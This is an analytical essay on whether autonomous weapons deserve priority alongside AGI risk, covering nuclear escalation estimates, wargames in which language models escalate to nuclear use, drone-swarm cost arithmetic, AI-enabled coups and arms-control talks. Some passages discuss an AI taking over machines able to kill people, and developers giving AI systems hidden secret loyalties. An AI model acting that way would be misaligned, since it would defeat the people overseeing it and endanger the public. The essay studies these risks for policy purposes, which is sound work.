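Aguirre's conclusion still holds after the correction, because a change of 1 in 80,000 is far too small for anyone to measure. The case for automation still fails even if the conventional war is much bloodier. One source that Bogosian cites gives a figure of 900,000 military deaths in the Iran-Iraq War, and with N that large the break-even point is still only about 1 in 4,400.

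The same sensitivity would strengthen Bogosian's case if automation made nuclear war less likely. Lowering the probability by 1 in 80,000 would save another 50,000 lives in expectation, as many as the machines would save on the battlefield.

### Aguirre's figures against Bogosian's

Aguirre assumed that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 billion and 7 billion people, and took estimates of its probability over the next few decades that ran from 0.5% to 20%. He then supposed that autonomous weapons would raise this probability by a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%. That is how he reached his range of 500,000 to 150 million expected deaths. (The top of the range works out at 140 million.)

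Bogosian replied in the comments that automation would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years if it cut deaths in conflicts involving states by a quarter. About 87,000 people were dying in these conflicts each year. He conceded that a 10% rise in nuclear risk would still outweigh the lives saved, but he thought 10% was too pessimistic. He also objected that multiplying the two lowest estimates together, and then the two highest, produced implausible extremes. He suggested a 10% chance of a war that kills 4 billion.

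The last column below shows how small a relative rise in the chance of nuclear war would be enough to cancel Bogosian's 650,000.

| Chance of nuclear war | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths from a 10% relative rise | Relative rise that cancels 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% |
| 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

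Bogosian's estimate of the lives saved exceeds the harm only at the very bottom of Aguirre's range. On the middle estimate, which is his own, automation would do net harm if it raised the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 10.02%. Later in the exchange, he wrote that the risk of escalation to nuclear war now seemed to him much more important than some of the direct effects.

The two men's main remaining disagreement is whether automation makes escalation more or less likely. In 2017 Bogosian saw no reason to expect less stability. By 2019 he thought escalation problems would probably get worse, but for several reasons he thought the danger was modest. A government can accept payment for a lost machine and let the matter drop, which it can't do for dead soldiers. Fast reactions also make a surprise attack riskier for the attacker. He compared a sudden fight between machines to a "flash crash",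 in which automated traders make a market collapse briefly, and noted that such crashes often don't cause recessions.

The comparison is less comforting if nuclear weapons are involved, because nobody could fully repair the damage from even one. By contrast, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall in *Out of the Loop* that the market recovered after the flash crash of 2010 wiped out around a trillion dollars in minutes.

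Bogosian also asked how leaders could see these weapons as nearly free of risk if the weapons were likely to cause a dangerous escalation. He thought someone should examine the claims about escalation carefully.

### Does automation make escalation more likely?

No nuclear crisis has yet taken place between autonomous forces, so most of the evidence comes from wargames, in which players make decisions for one or more sides in an invented conflict.

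**Language models as players.** The newest wargames have no human players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players control of two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

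Kenneth Payne of King's College London had found much more escalation in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). League and Dawson report that tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95% of his simulations. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* adds that none of his three models chose accommodation or surrender, and that a model facing a nuclear threat was more likely to escalate than to retreat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two earlier studies with similar results. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate, usually by modest steps but occasionally by violent or nuclear ones, and a 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

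League and Dawson suspect the design of a game matters more than the model. Their players could write their own moves and at first set their own goals, while Payne's players chose theirs from a menu. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say which difference mattered.

We can learn little from this about autonomous weapons. A drone that picks out a tank does not decide whether to invade a country, and an AI system that advises a president does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in War on the Rocks (2026), object that games between AI models offer little insight even into nuclear conflict, because people still control it. The results would matter more if states let such models direct their weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* anticipates a growing role for AI in selecting targets and judging escalation, though perhaps not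 in launching nuclear weapons.

Research on drones with human operators is closer to the question, and much of it supports Bogosian's view. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) had national security professionals respond to a wargame scenario in which an enemy shot down an American aircraft. He told randomly chosen groups that it was a drone and the rest that it had a crew. The results supported his theory that states show more restraint when they lose a drone.

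A real case closely resembles this. In June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) says no wider war followed because the aircraft was a drone. One case can't prove that, but it fits the experiment.

The effect on how often states use force is less reassuring. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, concludes from wargames, surveys and historical cases that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* gives a recent example of states firing more readily on drones than on crewed aircraft. NATO countries usually try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without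 trying to shoot them down.

Whether drones reduce the risk of a large war depends on how they change both the number of clashes and the chance that each one escalates. If they double the number of clashes and halve the chance that each one leads to nuclear war, the total risk is unchanged. Aguirre's formula leaves out the change in number because it compares one war with another and holds the number of wars fixed. The finding also answers Bogosian's question about how leaders could think the weapons are safe. Leaders might be right about almost every incident, but the total risk could still grow because they allow so many more incidents. Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard and denies that drones prevent war.

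His evidence concerns drones with human operators on the ground, so it can't show what happens when there is no operator. He told MIT News that the effect of more autonomy was still an unanswered question. The restraint also depends on a state having no deaths to avenge when it loses a drone, which would not be the case if an autonomous weapon fired on its sailors and killed them.

A government might also automate its forces because the danger of doing so can make its threats more believable. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it happen. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation works this way for nuclear threats. They described a future Russian invasion of Estonia to British members of Parliament and to two samples of the public, and varied the threat Russia made to keep NATO from helping. Explicit nuclear threats worked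 better than vague ones. They also found some evidence, though not entirely consistent, that a threat to launch automatically was more believable or more effective than one that left the decision to people.

Members of the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the politicians did not. This is worrying, since politicians have more say over what a country builds. Still, the survey only covers opinions about nuclear launch systems. It suggests why states might hand over control, but it doesn't measure how often this would lead to war.

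*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) put the more dangerous case, in which an autonomous weapon misfires, to 107 national security experts in 21 teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group with a new autonomous weapon faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommend rules for using the weapon. Whatever they recommend, the president orders it to fire automatically, and it misfires and kills members of the Chinese militia. The teams then plan a response to a China that wants either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

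The researchers had told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and had varied how well trained its crew was. China's attitude made a difference, but neither accuracy nor training had a statistically significant effect, although accuracy showed some sign of one. A later version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024) also compares each team's behaviour before and after the misfire. Teams that had already acted aggressively did so again 94% of the time, and teams that had begun by trying to calm the crisis turned aggressive 65% of the time.

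Those figures are alarming, but the game had no comparison group in which a human gunner made the same mistake, and the teams might have reacted the same way if one had. Twenty-one teams may also have been too few to detect a moderate effect of accuracy or training.

**Uncertainty about a rival's AI.** *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes games played in 2023 by 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience. The players faced a fictional nuclear rival that attacked their ally. Only some knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government. Both groups saw the same risk of nuclear escalation. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, players who did not know its AI capabilities hit back harder with conventional weapons, partly to compensate for their uncertainty.

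CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but its games don't fully support that conclusion. They varied what players knew about a rival's AI, and no player had to deal with machines that fought faster than people could follow. CSIS warns that it had few observations, and it wants more non-American players.

The most direct test of Aguirre's mechanism, and one of the oldest, is a wargame that RAND reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players could choose how much freedom to give their autonomous systems. The speed of the systems did lead to inadvertent escalation. Some players also changed the level of autonomy to show resolve, much as research on nuclear threats would predict. RAND thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

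This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that the mechanism can occur among people who are trying to avoid it, but not how often it would. RAND researchers were less worried about AI in general. In a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they described six ways AI could start a big war and argued that it probably wouldn't.

Bogosian was probably right that states react more calmly to losing machines than to losing people. But remote-controlled drones already provide that benefit. Autonomy adds speed and leaves no one able to call off an attack, the two features that worried Aguirre. It therefore probably raises the risk of escalation between nuclear powers, though the evidence is still too thin to say by how much, or to rule out that it lowers the risk.

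### Which weapons does the argument apply to?

The answer probably differs from one weapon to another. In a war that involves neither a nuclear power nor an ally of one, the chance of nuclear escalation is close to zero, so Bogosian's count of soldiers and civilians matters most. Aguirre's formula matters most for autonomous ships, aircraft and missile systems that might meet a nuclear rival's forces.

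Aguirre wanted to ban small drones first, not those weapons, and he thought that defences against missiles should very probably stay legal. He pointed out that an assassination by drone could start a war. But a swarm of cheap drones seems much less likely to set off a nuclear exchange than a fight between two fleets. The risk of nuclear war is therefore a better reason to limit autonomy in the forces of rival great powers than to ban small drones, and the case for that ban has to rest mainly on their possible use for mass killing.

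## Could autonomous weapons cause a global catastrophe?

Effective altruists who rank AGI far above autonomous weapons seem to assume that the weapons can't kill nearly as many people. Aguirre disputed this in 2020, arguing that small drones that hunt people could be weapons of mass destruction. He also estimated what it would cost to use them that way.

### The cost of 100,000 deaths

Aguirre counts something as a weapon of mass destruction if a single person can use it to kill many others with very little support. A nuclear missile qualifies, and so would 100,000 small drones that each find and kill somebody, if one person could launch them all. Rifles, tanks and bombers don't qualify, because the number of people they kill grows roughly in proportion to the number of people who operate them.

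The drones meet this definition only if they are autonomous. An attack with 100,000 piloted drones would need so many pilots that only an army could carry it out. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, similarly argues that the need for human operators limits how many remote-controlled weapons anyone can use at once.

Aguirre thought that factories might soon turn out such drones for as little as $100 each. If half of them succeed, each death takes two drones and costs $200. He doubled that to cover delivery, which gives $400 a death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. In general:

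cost per death = 2 × price of a drone ÷ share of drones that succeed

He compared this with a nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people. A warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. He concluded that the drones would be about as cost-effective as nuclear weapons to produce and use, and much cheaper to develop.

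Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, compared Aguirre's figure with published estimates for nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs $48.5 million. They concluded that drone swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. Excluding the aircraft and development costs, a B61 that killed 100,000 people would cost $49 a death, about an eighth of Aguirre's figure. But a government building nuclear weapons needs materials that other states guard closely, while drones use parts that anyone can buy.

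Aguirre's inputs are all estimates, and the result is very sensitive to them. If a suitable drone costs $1,000 and only one in twenty succeeds, each death costs $40,000 and 100,000 deaths cost $4 billion. A large military could still afford that, but a terrorist group almost certainly couldn't.

### Would such an attack work?

Bogosian doubted that autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, and gave his reasons in the comments on Aguirre's post. $100 drones had a range of only about 100 metres. The longest-range consumer models could fly between 1 and 8 kilometres, but cost several hundred to several thousand dollars. He guessed that small drones would fly at about 20 kilometres an hour in a city, so they would need half an hour to cover a radius of 10 kilometres, and people would warn each other by phone long before then. At any moment most people in a city are inside a building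 or a vehicle. They would have to stay there only until the batteries ran out, which he thought would probably take minutes.

He also expected cities to adapt if the threat became serious, for example by covering pavements or keeping defensive drones in crowded places. He thought that no terrorist group could acquire hundreds of thousands of purpose-built killing machines, because an order that large is a major industrial project. He noted that nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly three years after the Future of Life Institute released a film about them.

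Aguirre replied that the film was meant to be speculative, and that AGI and full-scale nuclear war haven't happened either. He pointed to the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone, as a sign that companies found such weapons feasible and useful. He thought Bogosian was assuming that attackers would improve slowly while defenders protected every vulnerable place. Even if that happened, people would still have to spend heavily on countermeasures and live with fear. Aguirre agreed that small states were more likely than terrorists to carry out attacks that kill more than a thousand people, but he added that manufacturers export their weapons and that governments sometimes lose control of theirs or pass them to armed groups.

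Evidence from war since 2022 answers some of these objections. Companies and armies are clearly developing the weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities already in service, including the Kargu and Ukraine's Saker Scout. In Ukraine, Russia has widely used the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and can reportedly choose that target with AI. It is larger and much more expensive than the machine Aguirre had in mind. It is harder to tell how often anyone lets these weapons choose their targets. Maas and colleagues found reports of drones in Ukraine capable of full autonomy, but it was difficult to establish whether anyone had used them in that mode.

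The war has also weakened the objection about industrial scale, at least for states. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the next decade. They took this as a sign that an attacker would struggle to obtain enough weapons for a global catastrophe. Ukraine's government has since reported making more than a million drones in 2024. People pilot nearly all of them, but the capacity to manufacture drones in such numbers evidently exists. Bogosian's point about terrorists still looks right, because it took a national industry to make that many. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* describes an attack on a Russian base in Syria in which the attackers had 31 homemade drones.

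Jamming works well against piloted drones, but this gives armies a reason to make their drones autonomous. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI targeting can fail badly in unfamiliar surroundings, such as when a system trained to recognise vehicles in forests is used in a desert. The estimate that half the drones would succeed may therefore be too high for now. But an attacker willing to kill anybody can tolerate mistakes that would ruin an ordinary military operation.

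Nobody has yet sent a huge autonomous swarm against an unprepared city, so Bogosian's points about range, speed and shelter remain mostly untested. One good field test could easily overturn my reading of the exchange, but on present evidence a determined state could probably build a force able to kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and a terrorist group probably could not.

### Could they end humanity?

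Killing 100,000 people would be an atrocity on the scale of Hiroshima, but would fall well short of a global catastrophe as researchers usually define one. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They concluded that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach it in the near future, partly because of the production limits and partly because states already have weapons at least as destructive.

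The first reason is weaker now than in 2023. By Aguirre's figures, killing a million people would take 2 million drones, which a country at war can make. The second reason still holds. A state would also have to deliver the drones to several parts of the world and get them past the defences there. A government that killed two million people in a single country would not have caused a global catastrophe under the definition.

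Turchin went further and asked, in 2018, whether drones could kill everybody. At the prices of the time, one small drone for each person on Earth would have cost at least $300 billion, even if every drone worked and delivery was free. He thought neither terrorists nor superpowers could pay that. For swarms to become a global risk, he argued, several conditions would have to hold:

- AGI arrives late compared with simpler AI and cheap manufacturing.
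- The price of a drone falls below $10, and perhaps below $1.
- Defences lag behind.
- Great powers come to treat swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians.

He put the chance of extinction by this route at about 1%. He gave no time period or calculation, so the estimate is little more precise than "unlikely". He also thought industry might be able to make tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s, but production is still far below that.

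Taken at face value, though, Turchin's 1% chance of extinction equals the chance assumed for AGI in the earlier example with 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who dismisses his number as guesswork should be equally suspicious of guesses about AGI, although many more people have made those. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. These are still opinions, but no comparable survey exists for drones.

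MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about drone swarms. They calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, so somebody might build such a force quickly and in secret. They add that a swarm is currently much cheaper to build and operate than to defend against. The hangar calculation only compares volumes, so it doesn't show that anyone could make the drones or that the drones would find their victims.

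The two accounts differ most over timing. Turchin's swarms are dangerous if AGI comes late, because otherwise a superintelligent AI would be the bigger threat. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, makes the broader argument that a different kind of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI's power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to come first and speed up science and industry enormously, with swarms as one of the results. If they are right, someone who wants to prevent the worst drone weapons has good reason to work on AGI first. If Turchin is right, the weapons are a separate danger that shrinks as AGI gets closer. Neither account gives much support to ranking autonomous weapons above AGI as a direct extinction risk.

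### Making other catastrophes worse

Turchin thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes, such as a world war in which both sides also used nuclear and biological weapons. People who survived the other weapons might then die in the drone attacks or lose the technology they needed to recover. The Center on Long-Term Risk sketches a similar war, which begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan after an arms race in drone swarms, bioweapons and new nuclear weapons. It rates the severity of AI-driven war as high and its plausibility as moderate. It is hard to say how many of the deaths in such scenarios would be due to autonomy, since a world war with nuclear and biological weapons would be a catastrophe without it.

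The most studied of these indirect routes is nuclear war, where even a tiny increase in probability could outweigh all the soldiers' lives that automation saves. Maas and colleagues think military AI is considerably more likely to cause a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through swarms. But most of the AI they worry about is not an autonomous weapon. They describe six ways it could lead to nuclear escalation:

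- States might let AI authorise a launch or choose the targets.
- AI might leave leaders less time to decide.
- It might fail in supporting systems, such as power grids.
- It might spread false information during a crisis.
- Hackers might use it to break into nuclear command systems.
- Its wider use by armed forces might upset the balance between nuclear powers.

Autonomous weapons belong mainly under the last of these. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, likewise calls the use of AI in nuclear command and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Maas and colleagues say that few states seem interested in automating the launch decision itself but think the possibility deserves watching. An effective altruist who finds the nuclear argument convincing therefore has a stronger reason to work on nuclear command systems than on drones that target people.

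Drones could still start a war if nobody can tell who sent them. Turchin points out that they are well suited to attacking anonymously or framing somebody else. Aguirre also expected autonomous weapons to be harder to trace. Bogosian asked whether there had been any unclaimed drone attacks so far, and suggested that doubt about the attacker might delay retaliation and reduce the danger. Either effect seems possible, since a government that doesn't know whom to blame may wait for evidence or blame the rival it already suspects.

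A large robot army might also make it easier for an AI system to take over. Turchin argues that an AI would not need to be superintelligent to do enormous damage if it could seize control of machines already able to find and kill people. Bogosian reasonably answers that a superintelligent AI could manipulate people, hack other infrastructure or build its own robots, so taking away one set of weapons would hardly slow it down. Turchin's argument is stronger for an AI of moderate ability, which might have few other ways to use violence.

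*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, a 2025 paper by Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, argues that debates about military AI have focused too much on physical weapons. Autonomous cyberweapons can copy themselves and hide in many places at once, which makes them harder to contain than any drone. The most visible military use of AI may therefore not be the most dangerous. This doesn't affect Aguirre's case, because he had set cyberweapons aside as a separate problem.

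### Soldiers who can't refuse

Bogosian and Aguirre disagreed about most things, but both worried about what a ruler might do with perfectly obedient machines. In 2019 Bogosian wrote that critics of autonomous weapons should stop concentrating on accidents and moral dilemmas and ask who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle, a question he considered more important and more neglected.

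He had been much less concerned two years earlier. A commenter on his 2017 post argued that autonomous weapons could let a regime rule without its people's consent and easily crush all dissent. Bogosian replied that governments already outgun rebels, that peaceful resistance works better than violence, and that lethal machines are bad at winning over a population. He admitted that leaders with an army of AGI robots wouldn't have to worry about their soldiers' loyalty, but thought this too speculative to plan around.

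By 2019 he took it seriously, because soldiers and police sometimes change sides, and a machine that obeys only the ruler would not. His examples of such defections were the revolutions in Armenia and Sudan and the fall of the Bolivian president Evo Morales, whom the police and army pressed to resign in 2019.

Even so, he was unsure how much difference the weapons would make. Rebels might get AI of their own, and armies that fight insurgents from behind armour tend to provoke more resistance. Automation could also leave a government with fewer people to call on. An automatic anti-aircraft gun, for example, has no crew who could be sent to guard a palace against a crowd. He also didn't think that all rebellions deserve to succeed. He concluded that there were only weak reasons to expect fewer revolutions, but that there was a small but serious risk of extreme autocracy.

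One reader thought Bogosian had underestimated that risk, since decent but weak governments might be unable to afford the weapons while tyrants bought them. Bogosian disputed parts of this but conceded that liberal states would be less willing to use such weapons against their own people, so the weapons would disproportionately stabilize bad regimes.

He was more optimistic about mass killing by governments, which he expected autonomous weapons to make slightly less common. He argued that the people who carried out the worst massacres of the past had rarely objected to their orders, and that machines would not also commit rape or take revenge. This seems too optimistic. Even if willing killers are easy to find, a government needs many of them, and machines would reduce that number. Aguirre pointed out that drones could pick out victims by ethnicity, language or clothing, and would leave the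 land and buildings intact for others to take. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the cases that might change their conclusion about scale, and say that these need more research.

Research on AI-enabled coups has since extended the argument. The researcher Tom Davidson describes three threats in an interview by Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Somebody might subvert an existing military that relies on AI, a private group might build an AI-controlled force, or elected leaders might use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The first two depend directly on armed machines. Elected leaders could make much progress without armed machines, but would find them useful once people began to resist.

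*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an automated army and police force would make a dictator much less dependent on human supporters, who can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a foreign enemy, an insider at the company that built the machines, or a sitting leader might take control of such an army. Machines also don't age, and their goals stay the same unless somebody changes them, so a regime might keep its values in force for an extremely long time. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential risk if it covered the world, even if most people survived.

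Bogosian's objection that armies could switch to remote control is much weaker here, because each remote-controlled weapon still has an operator who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

How soon this becomes possible depends on how much of an army the machines can replace. Drones can kill protesters, but they can't yet search houses, run prisons or collect taxes. A ruler who lost every human supporter would need machines that could do all of this, which would take AI fairly close to AGI. Machines could replace part of an army much earlier. Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 loyal soldiers to hold a capital, and autonomous weapons cut this to 5,000. The ruler still needs people, but could choose them far more carefully and pay them far better.

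The risk of AI-enabled coups is the best argument for thinking that autonomous weapons matter on the scale of existential risk, but it also overlaps most with AGI risk. A donor who already counts these coups as part of AGI risk can't count them again as a reason to rank autonomous weapons separately.

Bogosian suggested a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people. Aguirre had warned about weapons that can't disobey, but also worried that weapons able to disobey might refuse lawful orders. Bogosian's rule is narrow enough to avoid some of that risk, but a leader planning a coup would want to remove it, and Davidson warns that developers could give AI systems hard-to-detect secret loyalties. The rule would therefore protect people only if someone independent of the ruler and the manufacturer could inspect the weapons and prevent secret changes to them.

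## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons make AGI easier to govern?

The first reason Aguirre gave in 2020 for working on autonomous weapons was that governing them would be practice for governing AGI. This reason does not depend on how many people the weapons might kill. If he was right, they should matter even to someone who cares only about AGI.

### The argument from practice

Aguirre began with what autonomous weapons and AGI have in common. Both can lead states into a race, because each government fears coming second more than it fears a badly tested machine. Governments are likely to keep the work secret. Armed forces will certainly be involved with the weapons and may be involved with AGI. People may also be unable to predict or control what the machines do. The danger comes from the machines' incompetence at first and from their competence later on.

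Institutions that can restrain rival powers take time to build. Most of the bodies now writing rules for AI, such as the OECD and the international standards organisations, deliberately leave out military matters because this makes agreement easier. Aguirre worried that, as a result, nobody practises dealing with the questions of national power that would dominate a race to AGI. His concern has held up well. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

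He thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start, since they were unpopular and had few commercial defenders. An agreement would show rival powers that they can do better by cooperating than by racing, and it would set at least one limit on which decisions people may hand over to machines.

He also expected engineers and officers to learn not to assume that their machines will do what they want. It is much easier to build a weapon that kills enemies than one that reliably obeys the laws of war, and the gap may be wider than in any other use of AI. An army that has learned this might be more careful with AGI.

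This argument gets around the usual comparison of scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant raises the chance of a weapons treaty by 1 percentage point. The treaty would raise the chance of a later agreement on AGI by 2 points, and that agreement would cut the chance that AGI kills all 8 billion people by 1 point. The lives saved in expectation are:

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 16,000

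That leaves out anyone the weapons themselves would have killed. If the donor cares only about AGI, spending the same money directly on AGI diplomacy would be better only if it raised the chance of an AGI agreement by more than 0.02 points (1% of 2 points). Making the danger from AGI a thousand times larger wouldn't change which grant is better, because it would multiply the value of both equally. The choice depends on how much a weapons treaty would improve the chance of an AGI agreement, and how much a donor could achieve by working on AGI diplomacy directly. In 2020 no governments were negotiating about AGI, which made working through a weapons treaty look better than it otherwise would.

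### Bogosian's objections

Bogosian agreed that autonomous weapons could be good practice for AGI, and had made a similar point about software development, but he saw this as a reason not to ban them. If armies learn to build safe AI by building autonomous weapons, a ban would stop them from learning it. He wanted people to prepare to develop AGI responsibly, and thought a ban on the weapons would instead prepare them to ban AGI.

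Aguirre replied that he couldn't see what a ban would sacrifice. Hardly anybody was asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, so armies could still practise on non-lethal systems and on defences against other machines. He wanted rival powers to practise agreeing on which decisions a machine may take, and then enforcing that agreement.

Bogosian was thinking about what engineers would learn and Aguirre about what diplomats would learn, and a partial ban could allow both kinds of learning. The strength of the objection also depends on how the reader wants AGI to be governed. Anyone who thinks states should forbid the most powerful AI systems until someone can show they are safe would welcome a precedent for a ban.

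Bogosian also asked whether anyone had learned much from the 1997 mine ban treaty that would help with AGI. A landmine is technically a simple autonomous weapon. He didn't claim to know, and said later that the treaty might be a rich subject to study. Aguirre thought it was the wrong comparison and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He thought people had learned something from that convention about governing dangerous technology internationally.

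The Biological Weapons Convention is a better model than the mine ban treaty in one important respect, because the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the mine ban treaty, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia or Belarus began to leave it. But the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing. Such cheating would be even more worrying with AGI, since a state that secretly kept developing it might gain a decisive lead. The convention shows that great powers can agree to give up a kind of weapon, but that they need some way to check on one another.

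Third, Bogosian suggested that states could more easily reach agreements on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre answered that few people cared about such matters, so an agreement would prove little, and that the point was to succeed at something armed forces care about.

This is a good reply about internet connectivity but a poor one about supercomputing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so governments do care who has them. Training the most capable AI takes enormous numbers of these chips, so an agreement on how to count and inspect them would be directly useful for governing AGI, while rules about drones would be useful mainly by analogy.

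Bogosian and Aguirre also disagreed about whether a country should show restraint before its rivals do. Bogosian said a government can deter a rival from building a weapon only if it is willing to build one itself, and that campaigners who turn English-speaking publics against the weapons weaken that deterrent. Aguirre thought a government had to declare a weapon unacceptable, and be willing in principle to give it up, before it could make an agreement. The same dispute arises over whether one country should slow its AGI work first.

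### Lessons from earlier arms control

Matthijs Maas, who later led the study of military AI and global catastrophe, compared military AI with nuclear weapons in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). He drew some encouragement from the comparison, finding that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build them into institutions, and that organised groups of experts can persuade governments to accept limits. Both findings support Aguirre's argument, because norms and groups of experts take years to form.

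Maas also argued that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that nobody can fully prevent in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly. He concluded that promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate. If the same is true of AGI, a treaty that relies on a person supervising the machine could be the wrong treaty to copy.

The history of nuclear diplomacy also supports the claim that agreeing to limit a technology takes time. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, as a guide to governing AI. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not opened for signature until 1968. Diplomats in 1946 had to invent an inspection system within months, while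 the two countries were already becoming enemies. Aguirre argues for practising early so that nobody has to do the same with AGI.

Other scholars have argued that people worried about present AI and those worried about future AI should work together more. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division between the camps a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Maas proposed that the camps cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which people support the same policy for different reasons. A humanitarian who wants to protect civilians and an effective altruist who wants a precedent for governing AGI could both back a treaty on autonomous weapons without settling which problem matters more.

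That works as long as the humanitarian and the effective altruist want the same treaty. The humanitarian might gladly accept one that most countries sign and the great powers ignore, since it could still stigmatise the weapons and reduce exports. Such a treaty would not serve the effective altruist, for whom only the great powers' membership matters.

### The talks from 2014 to 2025

Twelve years of diplomacy provide a rough test of Aguirre's argument. If autonomous weapons are the easiest case, states should have made some headway on them.

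States first discussed autonomous weapons within the CCW at an informal meeting of experts in May 2014. According to the CCW's *Final report* (2017), they decided in December 2016 to set up a formal expert group. They have since widened the group's task three times.

| Agreed in | The expert group's task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Begin work on autonomous weapons as a formal group |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" |
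| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | Elaborate the instrument itself and recommend whether it should be binding |

The wording matters to diplomats because each version commits them to a little more than the last. The 2021 task, reproduced in CCW (2022), could have ended in a list of suggestions. The wording of the 2023 task, quoted in CCW (2025), implies that an instrument of some kind will follow, but "without prejudging its nature", so it could be a treaty or a voluntary code.

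Campaigners who watched these sessions were scathing. *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019) describes a final meeting that ran until 3:08 a.m. and produced a disappointing report and an unambitious plan. In *Road to nowhere*, Acheson (2022) complained that the group had again stripped its report of meaningful conclusions, although the first draft had contained much of what a legal response would need and most delegations supported such a response. Acheson belongs to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which wants a treaty, so these accounts are not neutral. But the pattern they describe, in which a majority supports a strong draft and a few states weaken it on the last night, has continued.

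From 2024 the Dutch chair of the GGE on LAWS collected the possible elements in a single draft. The group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any state could reopen a paragraph that the rest thought they had finished. Support for the draft still grew. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate from it, and by the end of the year there were 46. By September 2026 there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions for the Stop Killer Robots coalition (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

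The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its votes give a better idea of how many governments want rules. A resolution on autonomous weapons won 166 votes in December 2024, and another won 164 a year later. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to move on to negotiating an instrument.

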